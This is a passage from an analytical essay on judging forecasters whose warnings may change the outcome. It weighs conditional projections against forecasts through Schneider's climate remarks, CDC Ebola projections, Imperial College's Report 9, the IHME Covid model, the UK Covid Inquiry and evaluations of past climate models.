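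Schneider put the point more bluntly to *Discover* magazine in 1989. To get media coverage, he said, scientists have to offer "scary scenarios" and make "little mention of any doubts". He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and ended, "I hope that means being both." Critics often left out the ending. In 1996 Simon went further and claimed Schneider had advised scientists to consider "stretching the truth". Schneider had not said this, and Simon told the editor so after the issue had gone to press.

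In his reply in *APS News*, Schneider rejected the idea that the end justifies the means and said he had been objecting to soundbites, not recommending exaggeration. To resolve the bind, he said, scientists should find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and back up their brief public statements with articles and books that give the caveats in full. He also wanted them to tell audiences that the odds of a disaster are a scientific question, but that deciding what to do about it is a value choice.

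His own metaphor was a set of climatic dice. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones, so hot summers become more common, but no one can tell from a single summer whether the dice are loaded. The metaphor is a good answer to his fear about the following year, because anyone who understands it will expect an occasional cold summer. It is also short enough for a soundbite. The books help less, because few of the 50 million viewers will read them.

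Schneider's critics misquoted him, but they had noticed a real problem. He described honesty and effectiveness as things to balance, and listeners who know a forecaster is doing this cannot take the forecaster's figures at face value. Jonas was less cautious and even considered whether a noble lie might be needed to halt an ecological crisis. Such a lie would undermine his own defence of the alarmists, because an audience that suspects a lie should start with much less than 50% trust, and the absence of a disaster will not restore it.

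Listeners may not know whether to adjust a warning up or down. RealClimate, a site written by climate scientists, has described a "reverse double ethical bind" in which scientists who want action might play down the worst cases. They would do so to keep up hope, because some research suggests that fear is a poor way to get people to work on long-term problems.

### Too little precaution, or too much

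Tabarrok thinks the prophet's paradox leaves societies badly prepared. If voters give no credit for disasters that never happened, politicians will do better by managing emergencies than by avoiding them. He cites the UK's Covid inquiry, which found that planning had focused on dealing with the impact of a disease instead of preventing its spread. Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025) illustrates American unpreparedness with warehouses of rotting N95 masks.

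These failures are consistent with the paradox, but they do not show that it caused them. In his abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), Tabarrok attributes them to short-sighted voters, bureaucratic gridlock and fear of blame. Levmore, a law professor at the University of Chicago, objects that if politicians neglect a distant disaster because they will have left office before it happens, the paradox adds nothing to the explanation. He also points out that a disaster nobody prepared for is likely to end a politician's career, which gives politicians a reason to take precautions.

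Levmore argues that warnings can even lead to too much precaution. Suppose a leader warns that a neighbouring country is hostile and builds up the army. If the neighbour arms itself in response, the warning fulfils itself and the leader's reputation improves, even though both countries are worse off.

People also thank some forecasters whose warnings turn out to be wrong. In Levmore's example, a teacher tells a student that she is likely to fail a test, and the student studies harder and passes. She may be grateful for the warning because she has learned something. This applies when the precaution is worth taking anyway. Meadows similarly argued that clean energy would bring short-term benefits whatever happened to the climate. Business owners who closed for a quarantine get no comparable benefit, so Levmore's example applies poorly to the pandemic warnings that concern Tabarrok most.

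A quiet outcome can follow wasted precautions as easily as successful ones. Suppose that the harm in the earlier example would cost $100 million and the precautions cost $20 million. Heeding a reliable warner prevents $72 million of harm on average, far more than the precautions cost. Heeding an alarmist prevents only $9 million, for an average net loss of $11 million. An audience that cannot tell which it is dealing with should keep paying for precautions while it puts the chance that the warner is reliable above about 17%. If it treats warners fairly and its only evidence is whether the harm came, an audience that starts at 50% and sees only quiet outcomes will pay for more than twenty precautions before it stops listening.

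The audience could learn much faster by ignoring one warning, but at 50% trust it would run a 45% risk of disaster. A safer source of evidence is somebody else who ignored the same warning. Levmore notes that voters already judge policies this way. When a city hires more police to reduce crime, they compare it with neighbouring cities that did not. The comparison can mislead, because criminals may have moved to those cities, but it provides some evidence of what would have happened without the extra police.

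## The case for judging only the conditional claim

Both views so far make a warner's reputation depend on how other people responded. A third view is that the audience should judge a warner only on the claim that a particular harm will follow if nobody acts. The warner was right if that claim was true and wrong if it was false, whether or not people acted on the warning.

A conditional claim also avoids Jonah's problem, that a warning can become wrong because people heed it. The health agency's plain forecast of 0.9 became wrong once people reacted, but "if nobody reacts, the chance is 0.9" stays true, because their reaction does not change what would have happened without it. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about epidemic models that offer several projections, one for each possible response. If a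 government acts because a model's projections alarm it, its action affects which projection comes closest to events but does not make any of them false.

### Projections and predictions

Climate scientists already distinguish projections from predictions. The Swiss National Centre for Climate Services, in *Projection*, quotes the distinction from a 2014 glossary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* adds that a projection becomes a forecast or prediction once somebody labels it "most likely". The public can judge modellers by this distinction, holding them to an outcome if they called it the most likely one. If they said only what would follow from an assumption, they should answer for whether it does follow.

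The assumption that "nothing is done" can mean different things. In the baseline scenarios that the IPCC (2014) describes, governments adopt no climate policies beyond those already in force or planned. Report 9, the Covid-19 modelling paper that a team at Imperial College London published in March 2020, used a baseline with no control measures and no "spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". A society that only carries out its existing plans has done nothing in the IPCC's sense, even if those plans include many measures that a baseline like Imperial's would exclude.

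Forecasters can rely on the distinction between a scenario and a forecast only if they draw it in advance. Paul Ehrlich could not legitimately reinterpret his famine forecasts as scenarios years later, because he had said the famines would happen in spite of any crash programme.

### What to record in advance

To make a conditional claim checkable, a forecaster has to record five things before anyone knows the outcome: the condition, how outsiders will tell whether it held, the predicted outcome, the date, and the probability of that outcome if the condition holds.

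Warners can easily forget to say how outsiders will tell whether the condition was met. Because somebody always does something, a warner who says "if nothing is done" can always claim later that it wasn't. The philosopher Eric Winsberg makes this complaint about Report 9, whose defenders can answer any criticism by saying that people everywhere changed their behaviour to some extent. He accepts that this is true but calls it "extremely convenient".

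An example from the COVID-19 pandemic shows what rewriting a vague warning involves. On 1 May 2020 the biologist Carl Bergstrom and the biostatistician Natalie Dean warned in the *New York Times* against letting the virus spread until the population reached herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that the epidemic starts to shrink. They wrote that an uncontrolled pandemic in the United States "could continue for months after herd immunity was reached" and infect many more millions. Almost no outcome would have contradicted this claim, because it said only what "could" happen. Winsberg and Harvard (2024), in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, call this sort of "could" an "empty modal".

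The article's assumptions support a firmer claim. If each infected person at first infects three others, the epidemic starts to shrink once two-thirds of the population is immune, because only one of those three can then catch the virus. Two-thirds of 330 million Americans is 220 million. Bergstrom and Dean assumed that 0.5% to 1% of infected people would die, which gives 1.1 to 2.2 million deaths. The table combines a slightly lower death toll with an invented threshold for contacts, invented dates and an invented probability.

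| What to record | The rewritten warning |
|---|---|
| Condition | No US state restricts schools, businesses or gatherings, and people do not reduce their contacts on their own |
| How to tell whether it held | Published state orders, and phone-location data that show people mixing at 90% or more of the 2019 level |
| Outcome | At least one million Covid-19 deaths in the US, on the official count |
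| Date | Between 1 June 2020 and 31 May 2021 |
| Probability if the condition holds | 80% |

Winsberg and Harvard would still object to the numbers, because the simple model behind them assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and leaves out the seasons and chance. But a modeller who agreed with Winsberg and Harvard could lower the toll or the probability, and readers would see the change.

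### Testing a claim whose condition failed

American states did restrict schools and businesses, so the condition in the table failed, as it does whenever a warning works. Nobody can then judge the projection simply by comparing it with what happened. Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, explain that a projection may miss because its assumptions did not match reality or because the model would have been wrong even if they had. A projection that lands close to the truth isn't necessarily good either, because a model with very unrealistic assumptions should miss. The researchers therefore assessed the assumptions and the models separately.

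One way to test the model is to rerun it with what people actually did, as climate scientists have done with old climate models. This assumes that nobody has since adjusted the model to fit the results, and that good records exist of how people behaved. Records of official rules are not enough because, as van Basshuysen and colleagues point out, people in many places reduced their contacts before their governments told them to, and Report 9 did not model such spontaneous changes.

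An outcome can match a projection even if the original warning was wrong. Suppose a model projects 100,000 deaths if nobody acts and 70% fewer if schools close. The government closes the schools and 30,000 people die, as projected. But 30,000 people would also die if the toll without action were 40,000 and closing the schools prevented only a quarter of those deaths. The match supports the original warning only if there is separate evidence of how well school closures work.

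Another test is to compare places that responded differently. Winsberg uses Sweden and Florida, which took relatively mild measures, and concludes that Imperial's models were too pessimistic about such places. The Imperial team never ran the Report 9 model for Sweden, so he relies partly on a closely related model that a Swedish group ran. His comparison is a reasonable test of projections for mild measures, but a weaker test of the projection for no response, because people may have stayed at home without orders. The comparison also depends on the places being otherwise similar and not affecting each other. A country that stays open may have fewer infections because fewer infected travellers arrive from neighbours that have closed.

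Outsiders can also check intermediate quantities that the model predicted. A projection of deaths depends on how fast infections spread, how many infected people need hospital care and how many of those die. Some of these quantities can be measured before any response takes effect, while others affect the results too little to be worth checking. Van Basshuysen and colleagues cite an analysis of Imperial's model which found that the results were particularly sensitive to three of its many settings: how long people carry the virus before they become infectious, how soon they isolate, and how far social distancing reduces contacts. Judging the projection by these checks assumes that the later steps work as the model describes, but a model can be right about the first month of an epidemic and still be wrong about when the epidemic will slow down.

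Sometimes none of these tests can be done in time. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) cautions in a glossary that scientists often cannot verify projections soon enough to learn from them. Ortmann (2025) writes in *Performative paternalism* that anyone could defend a bad model whose forecast did not match the actual death toll by saying that it would have been right if people had not reacted.

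The best reply to this objection is to give an untested claim no credit. Warners whose conditions are never met, and whose claims nobody can test in another way, have no track record rather than a good one. The audience can still examine their reasoning. Winsberg and Harvard list some checks that scientists apply to climate models, such as whether a model fits established theory and how much its results change when modellers alter uncertain settings or use a model with a different structure. These checks can expose a weak model, but passing them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because several models may agree only because they share a mistake.

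### Whether modellers may aim to persuade

Some philosophers object that judging only the conditional claim ignores whatever good a model did. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare modellers to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he goes on smoking, drinking and hardly exercising. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody thinks less of the doctor for being unable to prove that he would otherwise have died. They argue that people who assess a model should likewise consider both its accuracy and whether it changed the epidemic for the better.

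They allow this only in hindsight, and oppose "wishful modelling", which means building or choosing a model for its effect on people. *How models change the world and what we should do about it* (2021), an LSE blog post based on their paper, gives as one reason that people disagree about which outcomes are desirable.

Winsberg thinks modellers deserve no praise for doomsday predictions that push people to behave as the modellers want. Precautions have downsides, and the public needs accurate models to decide whether the benefits outweigh them. If modellers first decide what people should do and then build a model to make them do it, the model can't help anyone make that decision. Van Basshuysen and colleagues also reject such models, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The disagreement grew later, when van Basshuysen (2023) argued in *Austinian model evaluation* that changing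 the world can sometimes be a legitimate purpose of a model, and that people can judge the model by whether it succeeds.

Ortmann doubts that the restriction to hindsight can work. The doctor surely warns her patient because she wants him to change, so van Basshuysen and colleagues' own example breaks their rule. He also thinks it unreasonable to ask scientists to pretend they don't expect the public to react when they do.

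Someone who judges only the conditional claim can accept Ortmann's point about the doctor. The doctor may warn her patient to frighten him out of smoking, as long as she gives him the same figure she would give a colleague who will never meet him. Whether he owes her gratitude is a separate question from whether she is credible.

### True statements about unlikely conditions

The doctor can still mislead readers through the choice of conditional claim. Suppose a million deaths were 80% likely if nobody acted, but there was only a 5% chance that nobody would act. The chance that nobody would act and a million people would die would then be 4%, but a reader who overlooked the "if" would think a million deaths were 80% likely. Critics make a similar complaint about the highest-emissions scenario in climate research. Readers usually can't correct for this themselves because, as *Scenario Design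 for Infectious Disease Projections* explains, such projections don't usually include the probability of their conditions.

An unlikely condition can also make a projection too reassuring. In early April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, projected about 60,000 Covid-19 deaths in the first American wave. Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, points out that the model assumed every state would have stay-at-home orders, closed schools and businesses, and severe travel limits until 30 May, and that states without these rules would adopt them within a week. Much of the country never adopted them, and by the end of May 107,000 people had died. Vox had already written in a headline that the model "keeps being wrong".

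Schroeder replies that the death toll cannot show this, because the United States did not adopt the strict measures that the projection assumed. He also argues that the projection was plausible, because Germany, which has about a quarter of the American population and took aggressive measures, had 9,000 deaths in its first wave. That is equivalent to about 36,000 in the United States. On his reading, the IHME described the best case and the public mistook it for the expected one. If the projection was right, about 47,000 people died by the end of May because the country did not adopt strict measures.

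This defence is only partly convincing. The heading on the IHME's website stated the condition, but the institute's director, Christopher Murray, answered critics by saying, "We were willing to make a forecast." Schroeder, who has co-written with Murray, reports the remark but gives more weight to the heading and the institute's papers. By the IPCC's standard, a modeller who presents a projection as what will probably happen has made a forecast, and 60,000 was much too low as a forecast.

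Forecasters could prevent much of this confusion by saying how likely the condition in their warning is and adding a projection for the response they expect. Different audiences need different figures. As Schroeder explains, a hospital manager who has to buy ventilators needs a forecast of how many patients will come. A governor deciding whether to close schools needs to know what would happen either way, and a single forecast cannot show this because it rests on a guess about what the governor will decide.

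### Who answers for the headline

People who report a projection can drop its condition, however carefully it was worded. Some journalists keep it, as Quartz did in *What the IHME Covid-19 model can and can't tell the US*, which explained that the projection assumed stay-at-home orders in every state by 2 April. But the White House cited the model to support a short extension of much weaker measures, whose effects the model had not projected. Such misunderstandings can do lasting harm. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that the controversy over Imperial's supposedly failed projections may have made the British government more reluctant to order a second, short lockdown in autumn 2020.

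Schroeder thinks several parties share the blame, and that the IHME could have explained its model better. Streicher and Broadbent (2022), in *Blame or reflection?*, discuss Winsberg's related argument that epidemiologists bear more responsibility than pundits for the harm their lockdown advice did, because they could credibly claim expertise. The argument also applies to foreseeable headlines, since an expert's authority is part of what makes a number worth printing, but it has limits because modellers do not write the headlines.

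It would be fair to hold modellers responsible for what they can control. They can put the condition in the same sentence as the number, describe the result the same way in interviews as in their papers, and publicly correct reports that leave the condition out. If they do all this, the editor or politician who dropped the condition should be held responsible for the misunderstanding. If they see the public treating their projection as a forecast and say nothing, they should expect the public to judge it as a forecast.

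## Epidemic projections: wrong, or acted on?

In September 2014, as Ebola spread through West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. It projected that without further action, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported cases. By 27 December 2014, the two countries had reported about 17,400 cases.

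The CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributes the difference to new treatment units, home care kits and changes in behaviour. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the CDC's role, credits the worst-case figures with helping to "stimulate a massive global response". By this account, people heeded the warning, and the response averted more than half a million cases. The CDC published enough figures for outsiders to check this.

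### How much of the gap the Ebola response explains

Meltzer and colleagues used a spreadsheet that divided patients into three groups: those in treatment units, those at home or in the community with some protection (such as safe burial), and those at home with none. It assumed that patients stayed infectious for six days, during which a patient with no protection infected about 1.8 people (0.3 a day) and a patient in a treatment unit infected about 0.12. In Liberia in August, only about 18% of patients had any protection, so the average patient infected about 1.5 others and the epidemic grew. With 70% protected, the average would fall to about 0.65 and the epidemic would shrink.

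Meltzer and colleagues projected 550,000 cases by assuming that the epidemic would keep spreading in the same way for almost five months. Nearly all of the projected cases were in Liberia, where reported cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Over the 145 days from late August to 20 January, an epidemic grows about 150-fold if cases double every 20 days, but about 800-fold if they double every 15 days. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged that it might be better to project only about three months ahead. They also wrote that the higher figures would become "very unlikely" as governments carried out measures they had already announced. In separate model runs, each month of delay in starting to isolate patients roughly tripled the peak number of daily cases.

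CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the projections for 27 December with the cases reported by then. The model had projected 226,000 cases in Liberia, which reported 8,012, and about 7,600 in Sierra Leone, which reported 9,409. An effective response reduces the number of cases, so it cannot explain why Sierra Leone had more than projected. If nobody had responded, the projection there would have been even further below the count.

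Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, estimated how many cases the response in Liberia had prevented. The original model had projected 23,000 cases by 31 October, and Liberia reported 6,525. Washington and Meltzer fitted the model to the actual course of the epidemic, which gave 6,218 cases, then reran it as if nobody had isolated any patients after 23 September. This added 9,097 cases, for a total of about 15,300. By the CDC's own estimate, then, isolating patients after that date explains a little over half of the gap between projected and reported cases. The other 7,700 cases might never have occurred anyway, or people might have prevented them by changing their behaviour earlier.

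Even the figure of one half depends on the model. Washington and Meltzer adjusted the percentages of patients in each group and the risks of infection until the model matched the reported cases, rather than counting the patients in each group. If the epidemic had slowed for some other reason, this procedure could still have led them to attribute the slowdown to isolation. An independent simulation, *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic*, also found that the average Liberian patient infected fewer than one other person after mid-October, and that the network of contacts had thinned by about 19% since the summer. But it combined the effects of public measures with those of people's own caution. In November 2014, Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues pointed out in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* that different models gave different results for Liberia.

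The dates also limit how much of the decline can be credited to the warning. Weekly cases in Liberia peaked at about 600 in mid-September, according to the CDC's update, and the projection was not published until 26 September, though officials may have seen the figures earlier. The treatment units that opened in the autumn probably helped bring weekly cases down to between 100 and 150 by the end of the year. The response averted a good deal of harm, but the projection for Liberia was probably also much too high.

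### What Report 9 projected

Imperial College's Report 9 had far more influence on British policy. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues published the report, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, on 16 March 2020, but their results had already been informing governments for a few weeks. Neil Ferguson, who led the team, sat on SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies.

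The team adapted a program they had written for pandemic flu. The program used census data to build an artificial population and placed each person in a household and, where appropriate, a school or workplace. About a third of infections happened at home, a third at school or work and a third elsewhere in the community. At the start each infected person infected 2.4 others on average, and 0.9% of infected people died. The team set the start of the simulated epidemic so that it reproduced the deaths recorded up to 14 March, then ran it under different policies.

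| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the US |
|---|---|---|
| No control measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Mitigation: for three months the sick and their households stay at home, and people over 70 reduce their contacts for four | about 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Suppression: everyone reduces contacts, with strict measures switched on and off over two years | 5,600–120,000 | no total given |

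The range for suppression is wide because the team varied how contagious the virus was, which measures the government used and how early it imposed them. With their central estimate of 2.4 for the reproduction number and all the measures in force, including school closures, the range was 8,700 to 39,000 deaths.

Public argument has mostly been about the figure of 510,000 deaths. The Ferret, a Scottish fact-checking site, ruled that it was not a prediction of how many people would die. Ferguson and colleagues did use the word "predict", but they applied it to an epidemic without control measures or changes in behaviour, which they called "unlikely". If they are judged only on the conditional claim, they stated the condition properly. They were less open about the model, so outsiders could not easily check what followed from that condition. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject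 to ethics review?* criticises Report 9 for leaving out the algorithm and for taking its estimate of the death rate from a preprint with some of the same authors.

The 250,000 deaths projected under mitigation mattered most for policy. Ferguson and colleagues described the failure of mitigation as perhaps their most significant conclusion, which they had reached only days before, because even the best version would need eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide. Ferguson told MPs that data from Italy and Britain had roughly doubled the team's estimate of how many patients would need ventilation (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2020). Until then, SAGE had been looking for a way to avoid a year of lockdown. The government introduced voluntary restrictions on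 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March.

As a forecast of what would have happened under mitigation, the figure of 250,000 deaths was probably too high, though nobody can tell by how much from the model alone. In the mitigation runs, most healthy people under 70 carried on as usual while hospitals ran out of beds. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour without orders, but they did not include this in the model.

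### Whether Ferguson retracted it

On 25 March Ferguson told the same committee that deaths were "unlikely to exceed about 20,000". The Daily Wire, an American conservative site, reported this as a "change of tune", and other critics took it as an admission that the projection of 510,000 deaths had been wrong.

The transcript does not support them. Ferguson said that the 20,000 figure came from the report of 16 March and assumed "effectively a lockdown". National Review pointed out that the report already included figures below 20,000, for scenarios in which governments repeatedly lift and reimpose restrictions. The Washington Examiner's *Imperial College scientist says 500K coronavirus death projection in UK remains unchanged* (2020) quotes Ferguson's attempt to clear up the confusion. He had given one estimate for a country that does nothing and another for a country that locks down.

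Britain did lock down, so only the smaller number, Ferguson's forecast for that policy, can be checked against actual deaths. Critics had accused him of exaggerating, but this forecast was less than half the true toll. By 1 June, 45,130 people had died in England alone.

In June 2020 Ferguson gave MPs some of the reasons why deaths had exceeded his forecast, which Imperial College London's *Neil Ferguson talks modelling, lockdown and scientific advice with MPs* summarises. Travellers from Italy and Spain had brought in perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 undetected infections in early March. His team had assumed that border checks missed two-thirds of infected arrivals, but they missed about 90%, so the lockdown began later in the epidemic than the team had believed. The team had also expected care homes, where about half of the deaths occurred, to fare better than they did. These are fair explanations,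 but the forecast was still wrong, because the word "probably" allowed for some doubt but not for twice as many deaths.

### Running the model again

Later that year, physicists and computer scientists at the University of Edinburgh used Imperial's program to reproduce what ministers could have known in March (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020, *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*). According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, they found that no form of mitigation short of a vaccine would have kept British deaths below 200,000. This supports Report 9's arithmetic, but rerunning the same program with similar assumptions can show only that the conclusions follow from those assumptions. It doesn't test the doubtful assumption, which was how people would behave.

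The replication also drew attention to an odd result in Report 9. The best mitigation policy cut deaths by 49%, but adding school closures to it lowered the reduction to about 30%. Closing schools for three months left fewer people immune, so more people caught the virus after the restrictions ended. Rice and colleagues found a similar trade-off between protecting hospitals in the first wave and preventing deaths later.

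*Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, a 2025 modelling study of 74 countries, used data from 2020 to 2022 and gave median estimates that closures had raised deaths by 7% in Britain and cut them by 73% in Thailand. The British estimate is small, but it points in the same direction and comes from a different model, which makes it better evidence than a rerun of the old program. A single death toll is also a poor summary of a projection, because Report 9 could be too pessimistic about mitigation in general and still be right that one of the measures might backfire.

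Three of the program's 940 inputs, the ones van Basshuysen and colleagues mention, accounted for half of the variation in its results, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021). Two of them, self-isolation and social distancing, depend on what people and governments do, so better knowledge of the biology would have removed only part of the uncertainty.

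### The Inquiry and the missing week

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported on the decisions made during the pandemic in 2020 (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*). It rejected the criticism that the lockdown was a mistake, because all four UK governments had received "clear and compelling advice" to impose it, but it concluded that they had acted too late. According to modelling, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July 2020 if the lockdown had begun a week earlier. The Inquiry also thought that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

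Critics focused on an estimate by Ferguson's team that 23,000 deaths could have been avoided in the first wave, a reduction of 48%. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. UnHerd (2025) complained that the Inquiry had refused to consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced mortality.

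Heneghan and Jefferson are right that the figure of 23,000 is not an observed count. The figure is also not independent of the people whose warnings the Inquiry was reviewing. The Scientist's *Counting the Lives Saved by Lockdowns* reports that Ferguson told MPs in June 2020 that acting a week sooner could have halved the death toll, which is nearly the same estimate. But neither point shows that the figure is too high. A separate study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated avoidable deaths by 1 June at 34,385, about three-quarters of the total.

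The two estimates differ so much partly because they imply different rates of growth. In the separate study, each week of delay multiplies deaths by about 3.9, both before and after 16 March. The Inquiry's 48% implies that the last week of delay multiplied them by only about 1.9. The Inquiry's lower figure is easier to believe because voluntary restrictions began on 16 March. If people were already seeing much less of each other that week, the virus was spreading more slowly and an earlier lockdown would have prevented fewer deaths. If voluntary caution had already almost stopped the epidemic, the figure should be lower still.

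### How much people would have done anyway

Voluntary caution makes it harder to judge how much credit forecasters deserve, because it has two causes. Some people stayed at home because they had heard that 510,000 might die. Others did so because a relative was ill or the local hospital was full, and would have done so without a forecast. Forecasters cannot claim credit for the deaths this second group prevented.

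A projection that assumes no change in behaviour includes deaths that people would have avoided by acting on their own. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* reports an estimate for eleven countries up to early May 2020. The 3.1 million is the difference between the deaths that occurred and those in a simulated epidemic without the measures. If people would have halved their contacts without any orders, much of the difference should be credited to them. *The coronavirus response*, a critique published in 2020, describes the same "without-and-with interventions" format in Report 9 and calls the results dramatic, which they are bound to be when the comparison is with a population that does not react to an epidemic.

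Two later episodes in England are more informative because the government did not tighten its policy. It lifted most of the remaining legal restrictions on 19 July 2021, the day after Ferguson told the BBC that 100,000 daily cases were almost inevitable. Reported cases began to fall within days and stayed well below 100,000 a day for the rest of the summer. When the Omicron variant arrived in December 2021, ministers kept to the milder measures they had already announced, and daily deaths stayed far below the worst scenarios their advisers had modelled.

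A new lockdown cannot explain why the projection missed in either case. Caution may still have reduced infections, and in July the schools also closed for the summer, so these episodes do not show how much people would have done on their own in March 2020. They do show the difference between a scenario and a forecast. An advisory committee that includes a very bad scenario among several has not made an error when the outcome is milder, unless it left out the milder scenarios. Calling an outcome almost inevitable is a forecast, and the one made in July 2021 was wrong.

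### Whether Covid-19 forecasting failed

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and the statisticians Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner made the much broader charge that Covid-19 forecasting had failed altogether. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance* quotes their list of reasons, which includes poor data, wrong assumptions, lack of transparency, group-think and selective reporting.

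Their charge is most convincing for forecasts of the next few days. People who died of Covid-19 had usually caught it weeks before, and Ferguson and colleagues put the delay between a new measure and its effect on hospital admissions at two to three weeks. A forecast of tomorrow's deaths therefore comes too late to change them, so a forecaster who gets it wrong cannot attribute the error to people heeding the warning.

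Some forecasts were very wrong. *Learning as We Go* (2020) examined the first version of the IHME model, which the White House cited. Daily deaths fell outside its 95% intervals in between 51% and 76% of states, when the expected share was about 5%. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) reports that the IHME researchers then widened the intervals so far that 74% of days in New York State fell inside them, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the ranges ran to hundreds or even thousands of deaths a day. After they narrowed the intervals again in May, 47.4% of days fell outside. The first version and the May revision both did worse one day ahead than seven days ahead. Schroeder defends the IHME on the grounds that many states never adopted the measures it had assumed, but that cannot excuse errors over a single day. Late and irregular reporting of deaths might explain some of them,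 but a forecaster who knows that the data are irregular should publish a wider interval.

Other teams did better in New York, where a model from Los Alamos National Laboratory came closest to the right coverage. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams, made one to four weeks ahead, and found that forecasts combining several models did best. But when cases were rising in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the true figure less than half the time. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that cases would stay the same. Unlike the first study, it found no overall advantage for combined forecasts when it compared the models wave by wave.

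Defenders of the early models usually reply that a dire projection changes behaviour. *MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC* makes this argument against the Harvard professor Vikram Patel, who blamed modellers' "mountains of dead bodies" for causing a panic. It adds that those deaths were projected for scenarios without any intervention. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* that policy changes also make forecasts less accurate.

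These replies work for projections several months ahead, such as the projection of 510,000 deaths, but are weaker for shorter forecasts. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner's criticism of the daily death forecasts is therefore well founded. They would need other evidence to show that the long projections were wrong, because comparing those with the eventual death toll tests the assumptions and the model together. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, October 2025 guidance for American health departments, recommends keeping forecasts and scenarios separate for a similar reason.

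The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub was set up to make testable long-term projections. Since December 2020 it has asked several academic teams to model the same scenarios, usually for three months to two years ahead. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, says each round normally varied two things, such as the number of people who get vaccinated and the arrival of a new variant. Vaccination featured in 11 of the first 16 rounds. Because every team had to give probabilities for every scenario, evaluators could later pick the scenario closest to what happened and score the models on that one.

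Howerton and colleagues first checked how long each scenario's assumptions stayed close to reality. They lasted 22 weeks on average, until a variant arrived that the scenarios had not included. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model, and its intervals contained the true figure about as often as they should. This is the best evidence that epidemic modellers can make good conditional claims about the next few months, and it gives them a record that does not depend on excuses for missed projections.

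That record comes from projections whose assumed conditions more or less came true, in a population that had already lived through a year of the pandemic. The modellers could see how people behaved when cases rose, whereas Ferguson's team had to guess in March 2020. The record therefore gives less support to projections of what happens when nobody reacts at all. These are the projections that frighten governments into acting, and they are almost never tested directly.

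## Climate, ozone and Y2K: estimating what would have happened

No government could rerun the spring of 2020 to find out how many people would have died without a lockdown. Climate modellers have the same difficulty with emissions, which depend on what people do. But a given amount of greenhouse gas warms the planet by the same amount whether or not anyone believes the forecast, so researchers can test the physics in a climate model separately from the modeller's guesses about human behaviour.

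### Grading half a century of climate models

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares projections from models published between 1970 and 2007 with what happened between each projection's publication and 2017, or the end of the model run if that came sooner. Its main count includes 17 projections: 14 from 11 early papers that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide concentrations behind them, plus the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. It leaves the fourth report, from 2007, out of this count because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

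Their first test compared the projected rate of warming with the observed rate. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Of the 17 projections, ten passed, four were too high and three were too low.

The second test compared the warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, in watts per square metre. Suppose a modeller projected 1°C of warming from 2 watts of extra forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.5°C after 1 watt. The projected temperature rise was twice the real one, but the ratio of 0.5°C per watt was exactly right, so the whole error lay in the assumed emissions. Hausfather and colleagues multiplied this ratio by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

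implied warming for a doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

Fourteen of the 17 projections passed this test. The table combines the two results.

| Result | Projections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 9 | Sawyer, 1972 |
| Passed only on warming per unit of forcing | 5 | Hansen, 1988, Scenario B |
| Passed only on temperature | 1 | Mitchell, 1970 |
| Failed both tests | 2 | Rasool and Schneider, 1971 |

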